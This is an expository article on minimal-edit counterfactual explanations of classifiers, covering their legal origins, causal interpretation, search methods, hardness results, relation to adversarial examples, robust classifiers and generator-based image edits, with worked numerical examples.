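# Minimal-edit counterfactual explanations of neural classifiers: what they show about sensitivity and when they mislead about mechanism

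## What a counterfactual explanation says and what it is taken to explain

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of a case, close to the original, for which the same machine-learning model makes a different prediction. It shows what would have had to be different about the case for the model to predict something else. Researchers have produced such explanations for loan applications, university admissions, diabetes risk and image recognition, among other uses listed in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020).

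Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with a fever. A nurse takes the patient's temperature, the laboratory measures a marker of inflammation in the blood, and a computer program uses the two numbers to predict a bacterial infection. The doctor wants to know why. The program reports that with a lower body temperature and the same inflammation marker, the prediction would have been "no infection". This statement is true, and the doctor can check it by typing in a lower temperature. It is harder to say what the statement explains, because the doctor could take it to be about the program, the steps inside the program, or the patient's illness.

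### Classifiers, boundaries and generators

The program in the example is a classifier, a function that assigns each case to one of a small number of classes. Its input is a list of features, here temperature and the inflammation marker. Most classifiers first compute a single number, the score, which may be a probability, and then compare it with a fixed threshold. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, write *f* for the function that computes the score and *t* for the threshold, so a case *x* gets one label if *f*(*x*) < *t* and the other if *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*. The cases whose score equals the threshold make up the decision boundary. With two features, one can draw the boundary on a graph with one feature on each axis. Every possible patient is a point on the graph, and the boundary is a line or curve between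 the points labeled "infection" and the rest.

On that sheet, a counterfactual in Freiesleben's definition is the nearest point to the patient that gets a different label, or the shortest step that crosses a decision boundary. "Nearest" depends on a distance that somebody has to choose, for example by deciding how many units of the marker count as much as one degree of fever. There may also be several points at the same shortest distance. The patient in the example might also have received the prediction "no infection" with a lower marker and an unchanged temperature, and the displayed sentence mentions temperature only because that change was smaller under the distance in use. A doctor who concludes that temperature was *the* reason can't tell how much of that conclusion reflects the classifier and how much reflects the choice of distance.

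Images complicate this because their features are the brightness values of individual pixels, and no single pixel means anything to a dermatologist. Many methods therefore use a second model, a generator, trained on many real examples to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic new image. A latent factor is a coordinate inside the generator that, when changed, alters many pixels together, for instance by darkening a mole. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) allows edits both to raw input features and to concepts that people have defined.

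A heatmap, the more familiar way to explain an image classifier's output, colours the regions that contributed most to the score but does not show what would have to change there. A counterfactual image shows the change. In an example from *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), an edit meant to turn "not smiling" into "smiling" made a watermark more opaque without changing the smile.

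### The 2017 proposal

The wording of counterfactual explanations comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if her income had been £45,000. In the general form, a classifier returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned a different score if those variables had taken other values "and all other variables had remained constant". Ideally, an explanation changes the values as little as possible, but they thought several diverse explanations would often help more than the single nearest one.

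*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of counterfactual explanation to Martens and Provost (2014), who studied a classifier that flagged websites with adult content. They explained each decision with a set of words without which the classifier would have labelled the page differently. Wachter and colleagues knew this method but considered it hard to extend, because it could only remove words, and removal has no obvious counterpart for a quantity such as income.

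Wachter and colleagues were motivated by a legal debate over whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gave people a "right to explanation" of automated decisions. They held that it contained no such binding right. They also thought that creating one by forcing companies to open up their models would be difficult, because the models are too complicated to explain to a layperson and the companies have trade secrets to protect. So they started from what an affected person might want to do, which is to understand why the decision was made, contest it, or find out what to change to get a better one next time. They argued that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic. They wanted companies to supply counterfactuals on request whether or not the law required it.

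The Court of Justice of the European Union has since ruled, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), on the case of a woman whom a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The judges found that the GDPR gives her "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and neither a formula nor a description of every computational step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the judges also wrote that the national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which is very nearly the 2017 wording. Such a statement describes only how the output depends on the input, whereas the procedure actually applied is how the score was produced. The judges allowed the statement to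 count towards explaining the procedure without examining this difference.

Wachter and colleagues adapted their formula from the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not believe it were it false. In the adapted version, a fact *q* explains someone's belief *p* if the person would not believe *p* were *q* false. A counterfactual explanation replaces the person with a classifier and the belief with a prediction. Such a statement describes the believer, and the belief may be silly. In their example, someone trusts a woman more because she is a Capricorn. It may well be true that they would trust her less had she been born in March, but that is not evidence about whether Capricorns are trustworthy. Wachter and colleagues therefore say that the approach "does not rely on knowledge of the causal structure of the world".

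They also had practical reasons for leaving that structure out. One of their test classifiers estimated diabetes risk from eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. A bank or hospital would find it extremely hard to model accurately how such variables influence one another, let alone explain the model to a patient. Another important use of counterfactuals is to find mistakes in the data. If the nurse mistyped the temperature, correcting the entry changes nothing else about the patient, so it is right to hold every other variable constant.

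White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, object that Wachter and colleagues move from a condition on knowledge to a definition of explanation without arguing for the step. Freiesleben notes that the notion of a "closest possible world" comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who wanted to use it to describe causal dependence. Freiesleben thinks this connection to causality is the main source of whatever explanatory force counterfactual explanations have. If so, readers have some reason to hear a causal claim in the sentence about the fever, but they still have to work out which effect the claim is about.

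### Interventions and causal models

An intervention sets a variable from outside. White and d'Avila Garcez adopt the philosopher James Woodward's description of an intervention as a switch. When the switch is on, it alone determines the variable's value, overriding the usual causes, and it can affect the outcome of interest only through that variable. Observing a value is different from setting it. If a nurse observes that a patient's temperature is normal, the patient is less likely to have an infection, because infections tend to raise temperature. It does not follow that setting the temperature to normal makes an infection less likely.

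A structural causal model makes the difference explicit. It has an equation for each variable that specifies how the variable depends on its causes. A crude model of the emergency patient needs three equations. Temperature and the inflammation marker each depend on infection and other influences, and the classifier's score depends on temperature and the marker. To represent an intervention on temperature, we replace the temperature equation with the chosen value. The score then changes because temperature appears in its equation. Infection stays the same because temperature is not one of its causes in this model, just as a drug can lower a fever without killing the bacteria.

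Typing a lower temperature into the program is therefore also an intervention, but on the classifier's input, and the effect is the prediction. The 2017 sentence is causal in this limited sense, and White and d'Avila Garcez treat the feature values as causes of the prediction. Shmueli and colleagues instead classify counterfactual explanations as correlational. The two descriptions are compatible because the edit does change the prediction, while the classifier learned its dependence on temperature from correlations in its training data, which need not reflect what causes what in patients.

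### Three readings of one sentence

On the narrowest reading, the doctor learns that this classifier returns "no infection" for this case if the temperature is lowered and the marker is kept the same, which a single run can confirm. Readers usually infer more. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old loan applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with $10,000 more in her account. She plans to save for two years, so she assumes that the answer will still hold when she is 34, and also that saving more than the stated sum could not hurt. Neither assumption follows from the explanation, and testing them requires querying the classifier at many points around both the original case and the edited one, or proving that its prediction stays constant over a whole region. White and d'Avila Garcez make a related complaint. If a bank's model would have accepted a Mr Jones at a salary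 of $35,000, he still cannot tell whether his score rises steadily as his salary approaches that figure or changes only when he reaches it, or whether $34,000 and a business degree would have been enough. They want every counterfactual to come with an equation for how the prediction varies with the features near the case.

Even on this reading, a counterfactual can be evidence that a prediction depends on a feature, but not that it doesn't. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then asked what changes would have given each of five students an average predicted score. In the final version of the test, the answers for the two black students included changing their race to white, which is evidence that their predicted scores depended on race. The answers for the three white students left race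 unchanged, but the researchers warn that this isn't evidence that race was irrelevant to their scores, because a counterfactual identifies only some of the things a prediction depends on.

A doctor might instead hear an account of the internal computation, in which the program detected the fever, classified it as a sign of infection, and used that to reach its decision. But one program could add a weighted temperature to a weighted marker, while another checks for fever first and uses the marker only if the patient has a fever, and both could change their output for this patient at the same lower temperature. Wachter and colleagues stated explicitly that counterfactuals describe a dependency on external facts and do not clarify how a model reaches its decisions internally. They regarded this as an advantage, since even their law school network, with two layers of twenty neurons, had 941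 weights. They also conceded that counterfactuals may be insufficient when it is important to understand how a system functions. Later writers have not always kept to this restriction. Shmueli and colleagues, for example, describe the field as using counterfactuals primarily to elucidate the "inner workings" of black-box models. Evidence for such a claim has to come from inside the network. An investigator would record the intermediate values that the network computes for the patient, alter some of them directly, and check whether the score changes as the proposed account predicts. Further edits to the input can rule out some accounts, but they cannot distinguish between two programs that give the same output for every input.

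The remaining reading concerns the world process, meaning the causes of this patient's fever and, perhaps, infection. On this reading, the sentence about temperature becomes a claim that the fever is responsible for the illness, or advice to lower the fever. Freiesleben separates explanations at the model level from explanations at the real-world level and allows a step from one to the other only where the model, and the translation of real things into its inputs, preserve the essential structure of the process. His example is an applicant who needs a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. By the time she achieves both, she may be five years older, and the bank may reject her for her age or be using a different algorithm. Wachter and colleagues also note that a rise in income may come with a change of career that alters other variables. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable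 Machine Learning* (2022) describes researchers who know that their analyses describe a model, yet often imply that the effects they found also hold for the phenomenon.

Testing this last reading requires a trial in which doctors change the temperature of some patients but not others and then look for bacteria in all of them, or an observational study with defensible assumptions about what causes what. Running the classifier can't test it, however many times it is run. Such studies are slow and yield mostly averages because, as Shmueli and colleagues explain, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment at the same moment. The doctor can, however, run the classifier twice on the same patient, with two temperatures, and compare the results exactly. A counterfactual explanation can therefore be definite about the prediction, but it doesn't test whether changing the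 temperature would affect the infection.

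## Finding the smallest input change, and why in images it is often invisible

A search for a counterfactual explanation has to balance two quantities: the distance between the edited case and the original, and the gap between the edited case's prediction and the desired one. The usual method adds the two and looks for the edited case *x*′ that makes the total as small as possible:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) + λ · *loss*(*f*(*x*′), *y*′)

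Here *d* is the distance measure the designer has chosen. The loss is zero when the classifier gives *x*′ the target prediction *y*′, and it grows as the prediction moves further from *y*′. The number λ sets how much the loss counts relative to the distance. If λ is small, the total can be lowest when the case is almost unchanged and the prediction is still wrong. Wachter and colleagues, who used the squared difference between score and target as the loss, therefore solved the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the edited case's score was close enough to the target.

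The calculation resembles training a classifier, except that it changes the case and keeps the weights fixed. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser able to train the classifier seemed to work about equally well. A search can get stuck at an edit that is better than any slight variation of it but not the best overall, so they started each search from several random points and kept the best result. They noted that the other results could serve as alternative explanations.

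### A linear classifier worked by hand

For a linear score no search is necessary. Such a score has the form *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*, which means that the classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and adds a constant. Let the threshold be zero. An edit δ changes the score by *w*·δ, so to reach the decision boundary it must satisfy *w*·δ = −*f*(*x*). Any edit splits into a part parallel to *w* and a part at right angles to *w*. The part at right angles makes the edit longer and leaves the score unchanged, so the shortest edit has none of it. That leaves a multiple of *w*, and only one multiple satisfies the condition:

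δ = −*f*(*x*) *w* / ‖*w*‖²

where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The length of this edit is |*f*(*x*)| / ‖*w*‖.

Suppose the infection program from the emergency department computes 2 × marker + temperature − 3 and predicts an infection when the result is zero or more. Both features are standardised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. A patient with a marker of 1.5 and a temperature of 1.0 has a score of 1. The weights are 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 5, so the shortest edit is (−0.4, −0.2). It lowers the marker to 1.1 and the temperature to 0.8, where the score is exactly zero, and any further step in the same direction changes the prediction.

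The example also shows why λ has to grow. With squared distance and squared loss, the best edit at λ = 1 leaves the score at about 0.17, still on the infection side. The score falls to 0.02 at λ = 10 and 0.002 at λ = 100, but it never reaches zero, so a program that must flip the classification has to set its target score slightly past the boundary.

"Shortest" has so far meant the smallest straight-line (Euclidean) distance. A designer could instead measure distance by adding up the absolute changes to each feature (the Manhattan distance, or L1 norm). A designer could also forbid changes to some features.

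| Edit | Change in marker | Change in temperature | Straight-line length | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Marker only | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Temperature only | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of these edits puts the patient exactly on the boundary. Changing both features is the smallest edit by straight-line distance, changing the marker alone is the smallest by the sum of the changes, and changing the temperature alone is the smallest if the marker has to stay fixed. One classifier and one patient therefore yield three correct explanations. The third mentions only temperature, although the score responds twice as strongly to the marker. Changing the temperature alone would also be the smallest edit by the sum if the designer counted one unit of the marker as three units of temperature, because the marker change would then count as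 1.5 and the temperature change as 1.

Minimising the sum of absolute changes favours sparse edits, which change few features. For a linear score, all the change goes into the feature that moves the score most per unit. Straight-line distance squares the changes, so one large change adds more than several small ones with the same total, and the smallest edit spreads over all features in proportion to their weights. This edit describes the classifier's local sensitivity more completely, since it preserves the two-to-one ratio between marker and temperature, but with thirty features it would be too hard to take in. Wachter and colleagues preferred sparse edits for this reason. They recommended summing the absolute changes after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the median value. A given change then counts for less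 in a feature that varies widely between people, and a few extreme values have little effect on the scale.

Their law-school network shows how much this choice matters. With straight-line distance on the raw numbers, the search proposed changing students' race, a variable coded 0 or 1, to 0.3 or −0.4. The researchers fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the nearer result. But the distance still treated a one-point change in grade average as equal to a one-point change in entrance exam score, although exam scores range much more widely. To get an average prediction for a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the search changed the grade average to −1.6 and the exam score to 45.9. For another student, it proposed a grade average of 8.4. When the researchers rescaled each feature by its standard deviation, keeping the same network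 and target, the edit for the first student became a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

### Searching a neural network

A neural network's score is curved, so no single list of weights describes it everywhere. Near a given case, the gradient takes the place of *w* by listing how fast the score changes per unit of each feature. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) analyses DeepFool, a method for attacking classifiers. DeepFool puts the gradient into the linear formula, takes the resulting step, computes a new gradient there and repeats until the label changes. For example, if the score is *x*² − 1 for a single feature *x* and the case is at *x* = 2, the score is 3 and the gradient is 4, so the first step is −0.75. At 1.25 the score is 0.56 and the gradient is 2.5, so the next step is about −0.23,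 which leads to 1.025, close to the boundary at 1. Gradient descent on the full objective works similarly, taking many small steps that reduce distance and loss together. Both procedures follow the slope from where they start, so neither can rule out a nearer stretch of boundary in another direction.

Checking every direction is not a realistic remedy. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results on how hard it is to decide whether some change of size at most *k* flips a prediction. For a single linear classifier or a decision tree, an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a ReLU network, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, the problem is NP-complete.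 A fast method that always worked would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The problem is hard even for a linear classifier if the edited input must also pass a plausibility check performed by a ReLU network.

Even a nearly minimal edit is hard to find in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and binary inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an objective value within a factor of 2^*p*(*n*) of the optimum unless P = NP. Here *n* is the number of units and *p* can be any polynomial. They prove the same for sums of decision trees and for nearest-neighbor classifiers. The proofs translate a standard hard problem, deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, into a search for a counterfactual.

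These theorems cover discrete inputs, and Artelt and colleagues say that the general problem for continuous features, such as temperature or brightness, remains open. They also point out that heuristic searches often return useful explanations without finding the best one. In an explanation of a network's prediction, "the smallest change" therefore usually means the smallest change that the search found. That change does flip the prediction, but a smaller one may exist, possibly to a different feature.

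Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove limits that would remain even with unlimited computing time. They define nine properties that a counterfactual method might have and identify seven combinations that no method can have. One combination has three desirable properties. The method always returns an answer, the answer contains only values that the case did not already have, and every case with those values gets a different prediction from the original. Distance-based methods lack the third property. In Amgoud and Cooper's example, a classifier picks the cinema for a friend who likes reading on a freezing day. If the friend liked skiing instead, it would pick the mountains. But on a mild day it picks the cinema for a friend who likes skiing too, so liking skiing does not guarantee a different prediction.

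The infection program behaves in the same way. Lowering the marker to 1.0 takes this patient to the boundary, but another patient with a marker of 1.0 and a temperature of 2.0 has a score of 1 and gets the prediction "infection". Amgoud and Cooper show that their properties distinguish five types of counterfactual, and that nearly all existing methods produce the least demanding type, which guarantees the flip only in the case at hand. They also study classifiers that can be written as a logical formula over yes-or-no features. For these, confirming that an edit changes the prediction takes time proportional to the number of features, but confirming that no nearer edit exists is co-NP-complete, so again a fast general method is unlikely.

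### From two features to 150,528

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue brightness value for each pixel, or 150,528 values in total. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a linear classifier gives each value a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001. Changing one value from darkest to brightest moves the score by only 0.001. But changing every value by 1/255, in whichever direction raises the score, raises it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255, or about 0.59. That is enough to move an image from 0.5 below the threshold to above it. Ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness, so each value has changed by one level, the smallest change the file can hold, and nobody can see the difference.

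Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because its effects mostly cancel out. It typically shifts the score by about 0.0015, nearly four hundred times less. A classifier can therefore be reliable under ordinary camera noise and still change its prediction after an equally faint change in which every part pushes the score in the same direction.

The formula for the shortest edit produces such a change. To bring a score of 0.5 down to zero, it alters each brightness value by 0.0033, which is less than one level. The same calculation that gave the doctor a lower marker and a lower temperature gives a dermatologist a second picture that looks identical to the first. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, meaning that the edit changes the prediction but is too slight or meaningless to change the true label.

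*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this arithmetic to explain why neural networks are vulnerable. Networks are nonlinear, but their designers build them from largely linear parts because these are easier to train. If this near-linearity causes the vulnerability, a crude linear attack should work. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the training loss for each image, kept only its signs, and moved every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increased the loss. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits easy to read, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. For a large classifier of photographs, they showed an example in which changing pixels by the smallest brightness step was enough to change the label.

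Researchers still disagree about how far linearity explains adversarial examples. Freiesleben reviews rival accounts, including a demonstration that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient and a proposal that the decision boundary is tilted and lies close to the real data. Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to patterns that do predict the label in the training data, but that people don't use and small changes easily destroy. The arithmetic above holds for any linear score with enough inputs, whichever account is right about deep networks.

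Having many input dimensions makes the minimal edit invisible, but the edit is adversarial only if it leaves the true label unchanged. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats the case where the classifier and the truth both have linear boundaries. If the input lies closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true one, an edit can cross the classifier's boundary without reaching the true one. This can happen even when the classifier's boundary is farther away, if the two boundaries run in very different directions. The argument isn't specific to images, but the problem is hard to avoid in practice when the inputs are pixels. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) still describes standard gradient-based methods for counterfactual images as prone to producing adversarial examples.

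### Whether the two are the same thing

From the start, Wachter and colleagues described the result of an attack such as DeepFool as "a counterfactual by a different name", but they gave two reasons why it falls short of a useful explanation. First, attackers use distances that spread tiny changes over many variables, whereas an explanation should change only a few. Second, the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible world. They wrote that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could characterise that space better.

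Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that the calculation is the same but reject both distinctions. They answer the argument from sparse edits with an attack that changes a single pixel, which for most images is enough to make the network give at least one wrong label. The edit is sparse and visible, yet it explains nothing. They answer the argument from possible worlds with adversarial images that still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera. They argue that the edited features must mean something to the person receiving the explanation, as income and body mass index do and the redness of one pixel does not. They imagine an explanation based on a unit inside the network that generally responds to hubcaps: had its activation been 0.87 instead of 0.32, the label would have been "car" instead of "building". They concede that researchers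 cannot yet reliably find such meanings, and give the example of a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

Freiesleben objects that meaning cannot distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactuals. People have built adversarial examples for tables of meaningful features, as when a loan applicant claims two more pets than she has and gets the loan. He distinguishes them by the true label instead. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. He supports this by imagining an image classifier that is never wrong. Starting from an image of a 3, one could still find the nearest image that the classifier labels 9, and that image would really be a 9. The classifier would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

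Freiesleben also draws a less important distinction, based on distance. An attack still works if it moves slightly farther from the original input than necessary, but an explanation that does so can mislead. If an edit raises an applicant's income and also changes her gender, when the change in income alone would have changed the decision, she will wrongly suspect that gender played a part.

This distinction is more useful for checking an explanation, but it requires a true label. For a photograph of a mole, a dermatologist can look at the edited version and say whether anything relevant has changed. For a loan there may be no true label, because, as Browne and Swift point out, when a prediction settles the decision there is no independent truth to compare it with. In the infection program, a patient either has an infection or doesn't, but the edited numbers alone have no true label, since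 a marker of 1.1 and a temperature of 0.8 could belong to a patient with or without an infection. The definition is also not generally accepted. *Counterfactual Training* (2026), which describes a way of using counterfactuals to train classifiers, explicitly departs from Freiesleben and treats a counterfactual as an adversarial example if the change is small enough, whatever the true label.

Pawelczyk and colleagues compare the edits produced by Wachter's objective with those produced by two attacks, DeepFool and a method by Carlini and Wagner. For a linear score and straight-line distance, they derive each edit and bound how far apart the edits can be. The bounds tighten as the original case gets closer to the target score. In the infection example, DeepFool returns (−0.4, −0.2), while Wachter's objective with equal weight on distance and loss returns (−0.33, −0.17), a gap of about 0.07.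 They state that the edits coincide exactly at a particular finite weight on distance, but by their formula the gap vanishes only as that weight goes to zero, which is equivalent to λ growing without limit in the objective above.

They also ran the methods on income, bail and credit data. For neural networks trained on the income and bail data, they ranked the features by how each method changed them. The rankings from Wachter's method and the two attacks had average correlations between 0.92 and 0.97, which is strong evidence that the algorithms do nearly the same thing when they use the same distance measure. But the researchers used only straight-line distance, so they did not test the sparse distance that Wachter and colleagues had offered as one difference between their method and the attacks. They also did not check the edited cases against true labels, so the experiment does not test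 Freiesleben's distinction.

In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) agree with Browne and Swift that adversarial examples cannot be identified by whether they leave the space of real images, since some stay within it. Unlike Browne and Swift, they think a suitable distance could distinguish these examples. They propose measuring how much an edit changes the intermediate values inside a separate vision model that is resistant to attack. An imperceptible pattern barely changes those values, so adding one is no longer an easy way to lower the classification loss.

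The objective includes the classifier, the target class and a distance, but not the true label or the meaning of any feature. We therefore can't tell whether the result is adversarial by solving the objective more accurately, and a better solution is likely to make the change fainter. Someone has to supply the missing information, either beforehand by choosing the distance and constraints or afterwards by looking at the edited case.

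### Classifiers whose edits people can read

Some classifiers give readable edits without any special distance measure. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) describe adjusting an image's pixels to raise its score for a target class. With a standard network, the result is usually a grainy version of the original, but with an adversarially trained network it looks strikingly like a member of the target class. They found the same effect under randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of the input, so the effect is not limited to one training method.

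In adversarial training, the training program makes the worst possible small change to each image and then adjusts the weights so that the classifier still gives the original label. In the linear image classifier, if each brightness value may move by up to ε, the worst change lowers the correct label's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 150,528 weights of size 0.001 and ε = 1/255, the reduction is 0.59 on every image. A weight is now useful only if its brightness value differs enough between the classes to make up for its share of that reduction, and thousands of regularities fainter than ε no longer do. The classifier has to rely on larger differences, so an edit must make larger changes to flip the prediction. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training of a larger network cut the error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the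 weights became more localised and easier to interpret.

Larger changes are visible but could still be meaningless. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain why they tend to make sense. Realistic images fill only a thin, curved region, or manifold, in the space of possible pixel values. Any small change to an image splits into a part that stays along this region and a part that leads away from it. Srinivas and colleagues prove that a classifier responds relatively little to the part leading away if and only if its gradient lies mostly along the region. For very small changes, this follows almost directly from the definition of a gradient. An edit that follows such a classifier's gradient therefore starts out towards other realistic images.

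They also prove that the best possible classifier has gradients confined to the part of the image that carries information about the label, such as the cat and not the sofa behind it. They hypothesise that real robust classifiers come close to this, and support the hypothesis with experiments. They reason that robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions equally, while fitting the training images rewards it only in realistic directions, so sensitivity survives in those directions. They distinguish weak and excessive robustness from an intermediate range that matches the best possible classifier, and find that the level of robustness affects both the readability of the gradients and the accuracy of the classifier.

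Other experiments support the link between robustness and readable gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the procedure by training classifiers to have readable gradients, and found that this made them considerably more resistant to attack. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports readable edits for networks trained against only very small changes. These networks were about as accurate as standard ones but not highly robust. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) suggested that, for classifiers trained to have small gradients, an adversarial attack might serve as an explanation.

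The grainy edit of a standard network can be an accurate explanation even if people can't interpret it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For a linear classifier, the most damaging change of at most ε per pixel is known exactly, because it follows the sign of each weight. With ε = 0.25, this change raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. To a human observer, the pattern of signs looks unrelated to 3s and 7s. Yet the edit involves no approximation, every weight is open to inspection, and the edit correctly describes what this classifier's score is sensitive to.

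The same can hold for an ordinary deep network near a given image, as long as the edit really changes its score. The grainy pattern is then accurate evidence of local sensitivity, even though it doesn't correspond to any feature a doctor would recognise. That sensitivity may be the most important thing to know about a classifier before it is used to read medical images. Retraining the network for robustness would produce edits that doctors can read, but those edits would explain the retrained network, not the one already in use. Zaher and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the ordinary classifier unchanged and taking only the distance measure from a robust model. The edit then flips the decision of the classifier that needs explaining, but the preference for visible changes comes from the robust model. A readable edit found this way shows that the ordinary classifier responds to the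 visible change, but not whether it would also have responded to a much fainter one.

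## Editing latent factors with generative models

A search over pixels can use any pattern, including noise that no camera would record. Most recent methods for images instead change only the latent factors *z* of a generator *g*, which produces the image *g*(*z*).

Consider again a linear image classifier whose weights are all 0.001 or −0.001. Suppose a mole covers 10,000 brightness values, and raising one latent factor by one unit darkens all of them by 0.1. Editing each value separately by the same amount, in the direction that raises the score, would raise it by 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1. The latent factor darkens every value alike, so if 6,000 of the weights on the mole are negative and 4,000 are positive, one unit raises the score by only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. To lift a score of −0.5 to zero, the search has to raise the factor by 2.5 units, which darkens the mole by a quarter of the full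 brightness range, a change a dermatologist can see.

The same holds for curved scores over small steps. The gradient for a latent factor is the sum of the pixel gradients over everything the factor changes, so sensitivity to fine grain mostly averages out and sensitivity to overall darkness remains. The classifier still responds to grain, but a search over latent factors can't easily produce it.

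### Searching inside a trained generator

The simplest approach keeps the usual objective and replaces the variable. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, introduced a method called REVISE, which needs a classifier with a computable gradient and a variational autoencoder trained on the same data. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a case into latent factors, and a decoder, which rebuilds the case from them and serves as the generator. REVISE encodes the case, then takes gradient steps in *z* to lower

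*loss*(*f*(*g*(*z*)), *y*′) + λ · *d*(*x*, *g*(*z*))

where λ now multiplies the distance. It stops when the prediction flips and decodes the result into a list of changed features.

Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on credit records. One client, predicted to default, was 12 months overdue and had spent heavily in each of the last six months. For a linear classifier, REVISE reduced the overdue months to about one and the months of heavy spending to nearly zero, and changed five other entries. An earlier method with no model of the data changed only the client's marital status and most recent payment, which it raised from 80 to 6,010. That edit is sparse but impossible, because it left the largest payment of the last six months at 110, less than the most recent payment.

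The generator did not remove all such contradictions. For a neural network, REVISE returned a counterfactual in which the largest bill over six months was 1,549 but the most recent bill was 2,060. An autoencoder learns roughly which combinations of values are common, but it does not enforce the rule that a maximum is at least as large as every value it is taken over. Joshi and colleagues suggest adding explicit constraints to enforce such rules.

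Zaher and colleagues point out that, for images, REVISE's distance term penalises pixel differences, which favours faint edits, and they describe two successors. Dombrowski and colleagues dropped the distance term and lowered only the classification loss, starting from the original image's latent code. Because a step of a given length in *z* can transform the image in one part of the latent space and barely alter it in another, Pegios and colleagues measured each step by its effect on the pixels or on the classifier's last layer.

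### Training the generator around the classifier

A generator trained without the classifier may be unable to reproduce the features the classifier uses. For example, *Explaining in Style* (2021) notes that a generator trained on retinal images may not reproduce the signs of a particular disease. If it doesn't, searching its latent factors can't show that a classifier depends on those signs. The remedy is to involve the classifier in training the generator.

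Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, which Singla and colleagues published in 2020, produces counterfactual images with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator that produces images is trained against a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. As *DISSECT* (2021) summarises the method, the generator receives an image and a desired change in the classifier's score. Training rewards realistic output and penalises any mismatch between the desired and achieved score changes. After training, a user can request a series of score changes and, without a search, get images in which the relevant visual features grow stronger or weaker.

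However, the series follows a single path. If a classifier uses both the ears and the eyes to tell cats from dogs, the images may change both together without showing how much each contributed. *DISSECT* modified the method to produce several paths by giving the generator an extra input that selects one of them.

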